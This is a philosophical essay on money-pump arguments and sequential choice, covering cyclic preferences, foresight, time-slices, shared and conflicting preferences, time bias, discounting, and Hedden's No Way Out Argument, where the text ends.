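# Money pumps against sequential decision makers who share the same preferences

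## Preferences, decision trees and the money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Decision theorists use money pumps to test whether preferences are rational. If certain preferences would lead a person who knows what is coming to throw money away, they count that as evidence against the preferences. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) traces the general idea to Frank Ramsey, who remarked that a cunning bettor could guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The first money pump proper, which concerns preferences rather than beliefs, appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955), which credits it to Norman Dalkey.

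In most of the literature, one person receives all the offers. But different people could answer the first and last offers, and then it may matter whether they have the same preferences.

### Preferences and prospects

Someone strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if they rank A above B. For example, someone who would rather have tea than coffee has the preference tea ≻ coffee. They are indifferent, written A ∼ B, if they rank the two exactly level, as most people rank two identical tins of soup. The usual notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, defines both relations using a single one, A ≿ B, meaning "A is at least as good as B". Strict preference holds when A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, and indifference holds when both do. Someone who cannot compare A and B at all is therefore not indifferent between them, since neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds for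 that person.

People ultimately rank outcomes. An outcome is a description of how things end up that includes everything the decision maker cares about. For someone who also cares about money, "has the job" is incomplete, because "has the job and is $20 poorer" and "has the job and is no poorer" are different outcomes. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a half chance of winning $10 and a half chance of winning nothing. A prospect can also give all its probability to one outcome, so a job offer with no uncertainty is a prospect too.

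Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how a rational person ranks prospects. On this theory there is a function *u* that gives every outcome a number, its utility, such that for all prospects X and Y

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ *u*(*o*) *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*) *p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*),

where *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in X and each sum runs over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a worked case. A traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok must have the same utility as the lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The scale is a matter of convention: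 with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the traveller's preferences are just what they were.

Nobody whose preferences fit such a function can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's number would then have to be greater than itself.

### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree is a diagram of choices made one after another. Its points are called nodes. At a choice node, usually drawn as a square, someone makes a choice. At a chance node, usually drawn as a circle, someone learns something without choosing, such as how a coin has landed.

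The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of Ulysses, who is sailing home to Ithaca past the island of the sirens. At the first choice node, he can have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation and leaves him no further choice. Or he can sail unrestrained to a second choice node, where he hears the singing and either stays on the island for good or sails home with his dignity intact. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that one could reach while following it. Ulysses has three plans: be tied up; sail free and stay; sail free and go home. When he sets out, he prefers the last, but the song will change his preferences, so he will stay once he hears it.

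### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the 1955 example as a scene in a dean's office. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). Two other contracts lie on the desk: an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate would give up $500 of salary for one step in rank, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But two steps in rank are not worth $1,000, so C ≻ A. The preferences go round in a circle:

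A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

The candidate starts with contract A, the full professorship. The dean hints that the better-paid assistant professorship, contract C, might be available for a bribe, and the candidate pays him $20 to swap A for C. The dean then mentions contract B, the associate professorship, which is more prestigious than C and pays only a little less, and the candidate pays another $20 to swap C for B. The full professorship is more prestigious still, so the candidate pays a third $20 to get A back. The candidate now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is already hinting at C again.

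Each payment made sense when the candidate made it, so the candidate must prefer C after paying $20 to A after paying nothing, B after paying $40 in total to C after paying $20, and A after paying $60 to B after paying $40. Keeping the pump going indefinitely requires further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the example of a stamp collector who pays 10 cents a swap, assumes that the goods can be combined with money and that the next swap is always worth some further sum to the collector, however much they have already spent.

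The argument needs only one loss, though, and it need not be money. Gustafsson uses what he calls a souring of a prospect A, written A⁻, which is the same as A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the decision maker cares about. For example, A⁻ could be contract A minus $20, or contract A plus a wasted afternoon. In the version of the pump that he treats as standard, the first two swaps (A for C, then C for B) are free, and the souring comes only in the last swap, B for A⁻. The candidate accepts that swap provided that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.

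There may be no such A⁻, since someone might hold cyclic preferences and yet refuse to pay a penny to satisfy any of them. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and that a small enough loss will be less than that margin. He concedes a difficulty for people who care only about things that come in discrete units, such as money in the smallest coin, and proposes to charge them a chance of the smallest loss instead. The exploiter then gets paid only some of the time, but still risks nothing. This seems a fair answer, because a preference that would not survive even a tiny probability of a tiny loss is hard to tell apart from indifference.

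### What the exploiter may know

The dean's office example has a gap as an argument, because the candidate hears of each offer only as it arrives, while the dean is working through a scheme. Someone who knows more can take advantage of even a rational person. For example, a dealer who knows that a painting is a forgery can sell it at full price to a sensible buyer. Rabinowicz says in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a convincing argument has to show that the victim's preferences work to the victim's disadvantage given the victim's own information, so the victim must know at least as much as the exploiter, including any plan the exploiter is following. Gustafsson sets the same requirement, but also records a variant, due to Briggs, that allows the exploiter to know more as long as the exploiter behaves as the victim expects.

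The story is easy to rewrite to meet the requirement. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty has an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, announce every trade in advance to a customer with cyclic preferences among vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. He also lets her name her own price. Suppose the dean, too, explains at the outset which three offers he will make. The candidate's choices now depend on how they use this information.

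### Myopic, naive and sophisticated choice

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make, so the dean's announcement makes no difference to them. The myopic candidate prefers C to A, B to C, and A⁻ to B, so they accept all three offers and end up having paid for the A they started with.

A naive chooser does look at the whole tree. They compare the prospects of all the plans open to them, pick a plan that leads to a prospect worth choosing, and set off on it, without asking whether they will later depart from it. The naive Ulysses sails past the mast, so to speak, fully intending to go home, and spends the rest of his life on the island. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "naive" and "myopic" as two names for one approach. Gustafsson keeps them apart, and the distinction is useful here.)

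The plans available to a naive candidate lead to A, B, C or A⁻, and for each of these the candidate prefers one of the others. A rule that permits an option only if no other is preferred to it would therefore permit nothing. Gustafsson tries a more lenient rule, which excludes an option only if some rival is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This excludes A⁻, because A is preferred both to A⁻ and to B, the only option that A⁻ is preferred to. A, B and C remain, so the naive candidate may aim for B and accept the first two offers on the way there. But at the third offer only A⁻ and B are left, and the candidate prefers A⁻ and takes it, even though the rule excluded it at the start. Considering the whole tree does not prevent this, because the naive candidate chooses a plan without checking whether they would carry it out.

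Sophisticated choosers predict what they will do later and use that prediction to decide what to do now. The sophisticated Ulysses knows that if he sails free he will stay with the sirens. He rules out the plan he likes best, because he would not follow it, and has himself tied to the mast.

### How foresight stops the standard pump

Sophisticated choosers use backward induction. They first predict the choices at the last nodes, then use those predictions to choose at earlier ones. This method applies as follows to the dean's three offers, where only the last swap costs anything.

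| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A⁻ for B | A⁻ | B | Accept, since A⁻ ≻ B |
| Second: B for C | A⁻, by way of the third offer | C | Refuse, since C ≻ A⁻ |
| First: C for A | C, since the second offer will fail | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |

The pump fails at the middle row. The candidate prefers B to C, but can foresee that after accepting B they would go on to pay for A, so the second offer is a choice between C and A⁻. Someone who prefers C to A will surely also prefer C to A⁻, which is worse than A. The candidate therefore takes the first swap, turns down the second, and leaves with C, having paid nothing.

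The result is much the same if every swap carries a fee, as in the original scene. Rabinowicz finds that in this version the sophisticated chooser makes exactly one paid trade and then stops. In the dean's office, this means the candidate pays $20 for contract C, which is an ordinary purchase because they wanted C more than A even at that price. If the candidate would instead rather have A with $60 gone than C with $20 gone, they predict that after accepting the first offer they would also accept the second and third, and end up with A and $60 gone. They therefore refuse the first offer. Rabinowicz also gives a general reason why pumps built in this way must fail. Sophisticated choosers correctly predict where their first trade will lead, so they make it only if they prefer that outcome to what they already have.

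This is a more careful version of an older reply. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees the scheme coming "need not act as if he wore blinders", and Dougherty presents that reply as advice to refuse the first trade. Backward induction usually recommends instead taking the one trade that leads to a better outcome and then stopping.

A well-known worry about the method is that it assumes people will keep trusting their own later rationality even at nodes they could only have reached by a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, therefore require less of sophisticated choosers, who need only predict rational choices at nodes they can reach without choosing irrationally. The worry has little force in a pump as short as the dean's. Rabinowicz points out that only the last node can be reached only by a mistake,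 and the rational choice there does not depend on expectations about later choices. The reasoning also assumes that only what is still reachable matters at a node, a principle that defenders of dynamic consistency have debated at length.

The more serious limit is that the result depends on how the dean makes his offers. In the standard pump, a refusal ends the offers. A more persistent or better-designed scheme can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences even if the agent has foresight.

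### One person or several

The table does not depend on who answers the dean. Suppose the candidate hears the first offer, has to leave, and asks a sister to answer the second and a brother to answer the third. Both siblings rank the contracts exactly as the candidate does and want the candidate to have the better one, and the candidate still pays any money due. The tree has the same nodes and outcomes, and each sibling can work out what the next will do, just as the candidate could. The mover at a node is whoever chooses there, so this example has three movers who share one ranking.

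The single candidate can be described in the same way. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment, treated as a decision maker in their own right. The candidate who hears the third offer is a later time-slice than the one who heard the first. Hedden holds, in *Time-Slice Rationality* and *Reasons without Persons*, that for judging rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two different people. This claim is contested, but one can draw the trees without accepting it, because they require only that the choices happen separately.

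Rabinowicz argues that separate decisions matter because an exploiter can profit only from someone who decides node by node. A candidate who could fix all three answers with a single binding decision at the outset would never choose the plan that ends in A⁻, because another plan keeps A for nothing. A person may lack the self-control to make such a decision, and a group in which each member answers one offer cannot make it without some way of binding the others.

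The movers agree in how they rank things, but not necessarily in how much they care about them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's holiday example, two people may rank every destination and every lottery the same way, even though one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot.

Ulysses wants different things before he reaches the island and once he is within earshot of it, and he is humiliated at the mast as a result. Gustafsson instead holds the candidate's preferences fixed throughout, so every time-slice ranks the contracts in the same way. The myopic candidate's time-slices still handed over $60, although Gustafsson remarks that one would expect time-slices with the same preferences to be able to avoid a loss they all regret. This raises the question of whether sharing preferences makes any difference to exploitation.

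## Shared preferences, conflicting preferences and how conflict is exploited

The siblings who answered the dean shared the candidate's preferences in a strong sense, because they ranked the contracts the same way and wanted the best one for the same person. People who say they "want the same thing" often mean something much weaker, and some of these weaker senses leave a dealer many opportunities to exploit them.

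### What "the same preferences" can mean

Suppose Anna and Ben each want a $10 note that is lying on a table. Anna prefers the outcome "Anna has the $10" to "Ben has the $10", and Ben prefers the reverse. They share a self-regarding taste, wanting the money for oneself, and it makes their preferences over outcomes conflict. The time-slices of one person can conflict in the same way. Someone who always wants the treat today wants it on Monday when it is Monday and on Tuesday when it is Tuesday.

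Two movers rank outcomes the same way if they agree about which of any two outcomes is better when the outcomes are described with names and dates. Unlike Anna and Ben, the siblings agree in this way.

People who rank outcomes alike can still disagree when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two parents care only about their daughter's health and rank every state of it alike. An operation has a 0.9 chance of curing her and will otherwise leave her worse off. If the mother thinks the risk worth taking and the father does not, they rank prospects differently. Now suppose they have the same attitude to risk, so that both would accept a 0.9 chance of a cure and refuse a 0.7 chance. They can still disagree if the mother believes the surgeon's figure of 0.9 and the father thinks the real figure is 0.7. In that case they rank all prospects alike but disagree about which prospect the operation offers,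 so they rank plans differently, such as the plan to operate if the scan is clear.

Movers who share their beliefs and their ranking of prospects will normally rank plans the same way at the start. But later movers may know more, and learning can reverse some people's rankings of plans even when their preferences over outcomes stay fixed. Elga and Gustafsson show this for people who dislike ambiguous evidence.

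Some decision theorists use "shared preferences" in another sense, to mean the comparisons on which two people agree, however much they differ elsewhere. In this sense, Anna and Ben share a preference for both of them having more money rather than less. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane studied compromises between two expected utility maximisers that keep every preference they share. They proved that such a compromise can itself be an expected utility ranking, with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, only under very restrictive conditions. They had earlier proved a theorem for people who value a prize the same in all circumstances. The 1991 theorem extends the result to people for whom a prize's value depends on the circumstances, as an umbrella's value depends on the weather.

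*No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each is 90% sure that he will win and kill the other, and each would leave town if he put his own chance of dying above 20%. Both therefore want to fight. If each man's utility is 1 for winning and 0 for dying, calling off the duel is worth 0.8 to him, since he is indifferent when his chance of winning is 0.8. Under a compromise that weights the two men's utilities equally, the duel is worth 0.5 on average, whatever probabilities the compromise uses, because one man gets 1 and the other gets 0 whoever wins. Calling it off is worth 0.8, so the compromise ranks that above fighting, even though both men prefer to fight.

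It also seems right. The men agree only because each is confident he will kill the other, and no single estimate of their chances would make both of them want to fight. So overlapping preferences are a poor guide to whether two people can act as one decision maker.

### Two paintings and one wall

Anna and Ben share an office with wall space for one painting, and painting A hangs there. Anna would pay up to $10 to have A there rather than B, and Ben would pay up to $10 to have B rather than A. A dealer who owns B offers to swap it for A if Ben pays $5, and Ben accepts. The dealer then offers to swap the paintings back if Anna pays $5, and she accepts. Painting A is on the wall again, Anna and Ben are each $5 poorer, and the dealer has painting B back and $10 more.

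Neither Anna nor Ben has cyclic preferences. Each paid $5 for a change worth $10 to them, and Ben ended up worse off only because Anna undid his change.

Foresight stops this at the first offer. If the dealer announces both offers in advance, Ben can predict that Anna will pay to get A back, since she would rather lose $5 than look at B. His $5 would then buy him nothing, so he refuses, and A stays in place without either of them paying.

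But the dealer can change the scheme. He tells Anna that he is about to offer Ben painting B for $5 and will make no offers after that, but that he will go away if she pays him $8 now. Anna predicts that Ben would accept, so she must choose between keeping A and losing $8, or ending up with B and losing nothing. She pays the $8, although they would have kept A for free if she and Ben had both refused. The dealer has told her everything he knows, and she pays because she reasons correctly about Ben. A myopic Anna would have kept her $8 but lost painting A.

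Ulysses similarly accepts the humiliation of being tied to the mast to guard against his own later choice. A mover who foresees that a later mover will choose against their wishes has a reason to pay for protection.

### Bets between people who disagree

Carla thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6, and David thinks it is 0.4. A bookmaker sells Carla a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and David a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry, for $5.50 each. Carla expects to gain 0.6 × $10 − $5.50 = $0.50, and so does David, who gives dry weather a probability of 0.6. The bookmaker takes in $11, pays out $10 whatever the weather, and keeps $1.

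Telling the two customers about each other may not stop the sales, because David's ticket doesn't affect what Carla wins or loses. But she might treat his doubts as evidence and revise her own estimate. If both their estimates moved to between 0.45 and 0.55, neither would buy a ticket at this price.

It is less clear that the bookmaker has exploited anyone, since either Carla or David will end up $4.50 ahead. Gilboa and colleagues compare such bets with ordinary trade. If one person prefers bananas and another prefers mangos, they both gain by swapping, and neither can be wrong about their own tastes. When two people trade only because one gives an event a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3, at least one of them is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a trade as an improvement only if everyone involved wants it given their own beliefs and there is also a single set of probabilities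 on which they would all want it. A deal between an investor who gives a start-up a 10% chance of success and a founder who gives it 90% can pass this test, because an investor who wants the deal at 10% would also want it at 90%. The bookmaker's sales fail the test because Carla's ticket is worth buying only if the probability of rain is above 0.55, and David's only if it is below 0.45.

The loss is easy to see if Carla and David are married and care only about the balance of their joint account. They now rank all outcomes the same way. Suppose they also rank all prospects the same way, by expected balance. The bookmaker explains everything, then offers Carla the rain ticket and David the dry ticket.

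| Tickets bought | Change Carla expects | Change David expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Rain only | +$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Dry only | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Both | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |

Whatever David does, Carla expects a better balance if she buys. If he refuses, she expects +$0.50 rather than nothing, and if he buys, she expects −$1.00 rather than −$1.50. The same holds for David. So both buy, and the couple lose $1 for certain, which both would rather have avoided. They want the same things and can predict each other perfectly, but the difference in their beliefs is enough to let the bookmaker exploit them. So if like-mindedness protects people from exploitation, they must share beliefs as well as preferences.

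### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who knows that his politics will change. In Hedden's (2012) version, from *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, the nobleman is a fervent leftist at 20 and will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, the most the law allows.

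The young man most prefers a donation to the left alone. He prefers no donations to two, because two would cancel out, and his last choice is a donation to the right alone. The older man has the same ranking, except that he swaps the best and worst outcomes. The young man donates whether or not he expects the later donation. If he expects it, he wants to cancel it, and if he does not, he wants to help the left unopposed. The older man reasons in the same way and donates too, so together they spend $100,000 on two donations that cancel out.

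Hedden calls this a tragic sequence, meaning a series of actions such that at every moment the person prefers some other series that was possible. Foresight does not help either man, because his choice is the better one for him whatever the other does. Carla and David were in the same position, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen without anyone scheming, though a broker who handled both gifts for a commission would profit from it.

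It is hard to call the nobleman irrational on this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* treats cases as philosophically puzzling when someone keeps certain large, ongoing concerns but serves them badly. It allows that inconsistency may be inevitable when a person changes so much that no such concerns remain. The nobleman is at least close to that, since he has reversed his position on what matters most to him, though he still has an interest in not wasting money.

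### Wanting the pain to be over

Some people act against their own interests without changing their values. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a patient who is time-biased, meaning she prefers pain to be in the past rather than the future. She is also risk-averse, so when she faces an even chance of a good and a bad outcome, she will accept a slightly worse average to bring the two closer together.

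A patient enters hospital on Monday with an even chance of having either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. A drug will stop her from remembering on Wednesday whether she had surgery on Tuesday. On Monday a doctor offers her a pill called Help Early, which shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes in the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes in the late course. On Wednesday the doctor offers another pill, Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes in the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes in the late course. She knows all this from the start.

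The table gives the pain still ahead of her on each day, first for the early course and then for the late one.

| Pills taken | Ahead on Monday | Gap | Ahead on Wednesday | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5h / 3h | 2h | 1h / 3h | 2h |
| Help Early only | 4h 31m / 3h 31m | 1h | 31m / 3h 31m | 3h |
| Help Late only | 5h 30m / 2h 30m | 3h | 1h 30m / 2h 30m | 1h |
| Both | 5h 1m / 3h 1m | 2h | 1h 1m / 3h 1m | 2h |

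On Monday the early course is the worse outcome because it involves more pain. Help Early narrows the gap by an hour, whether or not she will take Help Late, and raises her expected pain by only one minute. Dougherty assumes that she accepts this increase. By Wednesday the four hours of pain on Tuesday are either over or never happened, so the late course is now the worse outcome. Help Late narrows that gap by an hour and leaves her expected pain unchanged, whether or not she took Help Early. She therefore takes both pills. Their effects cancel except for one extra minute of pain on Thursday in either course.

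The Monday patient and the Wednesday patient share a taste in the way that Anna and Ben do when each wants to have the $10. Both want the pain to be in the past, but different hours are past on each day, so they rank the same four outcomes differently. On Monday she ranks Help Early alone best and Help Late alone worst, and on Wednesday she reverses the two. On both days she prefers taking neither pill to taking both.

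Dougherty thinks the patient's shift in preferences is harder to defend than a change in someone's politics. A convert rejects their old views, whereas the time-biased patient endorses both of her rankings, each for the day she holds it. He tentatively concludes that time bias is irrational, but concedes that the argument weakens the more we think of time-slices as different agents, since it isn't irrational to have preferences that fit poorly with other people's. Hedden, who treats time-slices much like different agents, holds that the extra minute doesn't show that the patient is irrational, because no time-slice chooses the whole sequence.

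### Discounting and the plan for tomorrow

Impatience can produce the same kind of conflict without any risk. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who plans how to spread their consumption over time. At date τ this person wants to maximise

∫ λ(*t* − τ) *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*,

where *C*(*t*) is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the satisfaction it gives at that time, and λ is the weight put on satisfaction that is *t* − τ away. The weight depends on distance from the present rather than on the calendar. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday has a reason that stays the same as the date approaches. Someone who cares about it more because it is now close does not.

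Suppose Nora gives satisfaction a weight of 1 today, 0.6 tomorrow and 0.5 the day after. She can have 10 units of satisfaction on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. On Monday the 10 units are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her and the 15 are worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday the 10 units are worth 10 and the 15 are worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, so she takes the 10. She has learnt nothing since Monday and still has the same weights.

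If the weights had been 1, 0.6 and 0.36, each day's delay would have reduced the weight by the same proportion. Nora would then have preferred the 10 units both when choosing on Monday (6 against 5.4) and when choosing on Tuesday (10 against 9). Strotz proved that, in general, choosers of this type still prefer their original plans on reconsideration only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that λ(*t*) = *k*<sup>*t*</sup> for some number *k*.

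A dealer can treat Nora's time-slices as he treated Anna and Ben. Suppose she is naive and starts with a voucher for the 10 units on Tuesday. On Monday she gives up 1 unit to exchange it for the 15 units on Wednesday, since 7.5 − 1 is more than 6. On Tuesday she gives up another half unit to change back, since 10 − 0.5 is more than 9. She ends up with her original voucher and has lost 1.5 units. A sophisticated Nora foresees the second exchange and refuses the first.

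But if Nora is sophisticated and free to choose either option on Tuesday, she will pay someone to take the choice away. She predicts that she will take the 10 units, which are worth 6 to her on Monday. If a bank charges 1 unit on Monday to lock her into waiting, she gets 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, so she accepts. She has paid for something she could have had for free by waiting, just as Anna paid the dealer to go away.

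Strotz thought that such payments were common and rational. His examples were Christmas savings clubs that paid poor rates of interest and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine. He called this strategy precommitment. People who cannot bind themselves may instead use what he called consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. For Nora, that means accepting on Monday that she will take the 10 units.

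### Groups whose members discount at different rates

A group can change its mind even if each member discounts at a constant rate and so never does. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a household in which Constantine multiplies the value of a reward by 0.5 for each day of delay and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. Both enjoy whichever reward the household chooses, and it chooses the one with the larger total value to the two of them. Ten units today are worth 10 + 10 = 20, and fifteen tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the household takes the ten. If both rewards come a day later, the ten are worth 13 and the fifteen 13.35, so it plans to wait for the fifteen. After a day has passed, it faces the first comparison again and takes the ten instead. Constantine preferred the ten throughout, and Patience the fifteen.

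This happens because Constantine's concern for distant rewards fades faster, so Patience has more influence over decisions about them. Jackson and Yariv prove that any group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities is biased towards the present in this way if all members enjoy consumption alike and at least two with positive weight discount at different rates.

Their main theorem covers every smooth way of combining the members' utilities into a single group utility. If members discount at different rates and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, the group can be time-consistent only if it adopts one member's discount rate. When no two members share a rate, that member is in effect a dictator.

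The proof relies on plans that everyone ranks in the same order, but whose order reverses under a compromise discount rate. The example below has three plans for consumption over three days, with Jackson and Yariv's discount factors and round numbers.

| Plan | Counts the first day only | Halves the value each day | Counts all days equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
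| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose the group has two members, one who counts only the first day and one who counts all days equally. Both prefer getting 11, 4 and 16 on successive days to getting 10 each day. If the group compromises by halving the weight it gives each successive day, it prefers 10 each day. As with the duellists, the compromise overrules a preference both members share, but here no mistaken belief is involved.

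Suppose the person who halves the value each day joins as a third member, and the three vote. One majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10; a different majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16; and a third prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no member's own preferences do. If the committee votes on each offer as it comes, the dean can get it to switch through his three contracts and back to the first.

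Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv ask for more than time consistency. A group is time-consistent in the ordinary sense if the plan it ranks best today is still the one it ranks best tomorrow. Jackson and Yariv also implicitly assume that the group judges the future by the same rule at every date, which Millner and Heal call time invariance. It is the group's version of the self-regarding taste that Nora keeps from Monday to Tuesday. A group that gives up time invariance can be time-consistent without a dictator if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor each day.

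In the household, this means weighting Constantine and Patience equally on the first day and 0.5 to 0.8 on the second. On the second day, ten units immediately are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, and fifteen units a day later are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35. These values are the same as on the first day, so the household carries out its plan.

The objection is correct, but under the solution Patience's weight is about 110 times Constantine's by the tenth day after the start. Millner and Heal defend shifting weights with the story of twins who inherit a fortune and split it equally. Ada spends fast and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who judged only the future by the original rule would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. The story is persuasive where each person has their own share, but Constantine has to live with the same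 choices as Patience every day, and he may not see why his wishes should count for almost nothing by the end of next week. Millner and Heal themselves expect time invariance to describe behaviour better where successive generations decide, because past and future generations have no vote.

### What commitment and bargaining can repair

Anna could have avoided paying the dealer. Before he arrives, she can offer Ben $4 for a binding promise to turn the dealer down. Ben should accept, because he can predict that otherwise Anna will pay the dealer $8 and Ben will get nothing. They keep painting A, and the dealer gets no money. The promise has to be binding, because otherwise Ben would take the $4 and then buy painting B.

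Carla and David can likewise agree not to bet from the joint account, since they both prefer not betting to losing $1. If they keep separate accounts, they can bet $5 each against each other without the bookmaker. This saves the bookmaker's fee, so each expects to gain $1 instead of $0.50. By the test Gilboa and colleagues propose, however, this bet is still no improvement on not betting.

A person's earlier and later selves cannot bargain like this, because the later one is not there to offer anything. The earlier self can only commit, and does so to get what they want. If the young nobleman could bind his older self, he would sign the donation to the left and forbid the one to the right rather than arrange a truce. The patient could avoid the certain extra minute by binding herself on Monday, but the arrangement she ranks highest then, taking Help Early and ruling out Help Late, is the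 one she will like least on Wednesday. Strotz asked whose wishes should prevail when someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later wants to revoke it. He compared one person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and he did not think the question had an easy answer.

Commitment is also worthwhile only if its drawbacks are small. If only an outsider can provide it, the outsider can charge for it, as the bank charged Nora. It also rules out options that a person might later have good reason to want, which is Strotz's explanation of why people do not bind themselves more often.

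Some philosophers go further and say that people like the patient lose only because they cannot bind themselves, so their losses are no evidence against their preferences. Dougherty points out that this defence would also excuse cyclic preferences, since people who have them could also avoid the pump by making a binding decision at the outset.

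## Is a money pump a prisoner's dilemma with oneself?

Unlike Dougherty, Hedden doesn't count a predictable loss as evidence against either time bias or cyclic preferences. In his 2012 thesis and in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), he compares the victim of a money pump to two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose sensibly but both end up worse off than they had to be. Few philosophers call those two people irrational, and Hedden thinks we should be just as reluctant to call one person's time-slices irrational.

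### Two prisoners

*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart 2023) describes a case in which the police arrest Andy and Betty for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. Each can keep quiet ("cooperate") or inform on the other ("defect"), and each wants to spend as little time in prison as possible. The table gives their sentences in years.

| | Betty keeps quiet | Betty informs |
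|---|---|---|
| **Andy keeps quiet** | Andy 1, Betty 1 | Andy 10, Betty 0 |
| **Andy informs** | Andy 0, Betty 10 | Andy 7, Betty 7 |

If Betty keeps quiet, Andy goes free if he informs, but serves a year if he doesn't. If she informs, he serves seven years if he informs too, and ten if he doesn't. Betty is in the same position, so both inform and serve seven years, when they would have served one if both had kept quiet.

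According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The dilemma requires only that each player prefers to defect whatever the other does, and that each would rather both cooperated than both defected. It doesn't matter how strong these preferences are, or how one player's compare with the other's.

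### Hedden's two-step tree

Hedden represents tragic sequences with a tree in which someone goes UP or DOWN at one node, and then UP or DOWN again at a later one. Let "UP-DOWN" stand for going up first and down second. The movers have these preferences:

| Mover | Preferences |
|---|---|
| First | UP-UP ≻ DOWN-UP, and UP-DOWN ≻ DOWN-DOWN |
| Second | UP-UP ≻ UP-DOWN, and DOWN-UP ≻ DOWN-DOWN |
| Both | DOWN-DOWN ≻ UP-UP |

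Each mover prefers to go UP whatever the other does, but both prefer two DOWN moves to two UP moves. These preferences create a prisoner's dilemma, with two time-slices instead of two prisoners and going UP instead of informing. The Russian nobleman goes UP by making a donation, and the hospital patient does so by taking a pill.

In Hedden's money pump, a customer prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, and she owns one of each. A dealer offers her three swaps in turn, for 10 cents each. She can trade her cherry pie for a blueberry pie, then a blueberry pie for an apple pie, then an apple pie for a cherry pie. The dealer will make each offer regardless of how she answered the earlier ones. She prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the others, so she accepts all three and ends up with the pies she started with and 30 cents less. Foresight doesn't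 save her as it saved the dean's candidate, because refusing one swap doesn't stop the dealer from offering the next.

### The No Way Out Argument

Philosophers often infer directly from a tragic sequence that the preferences behind it are irrational. Hedden thinks this inference needs an argument, so he constructs the best one he can and then attacks it. He calls it the No Way Out Argument:

- **P1.** Preferences are irrational if there are cases where, whatever the person does, they will have done something that they rationally ought not to have done, given those preferences.
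- **P2.** Anyone whose preferences lead to tragic sequences will sometimes be in such a case.
- **C.** So preferences that lead to tragic sequences are irrational.

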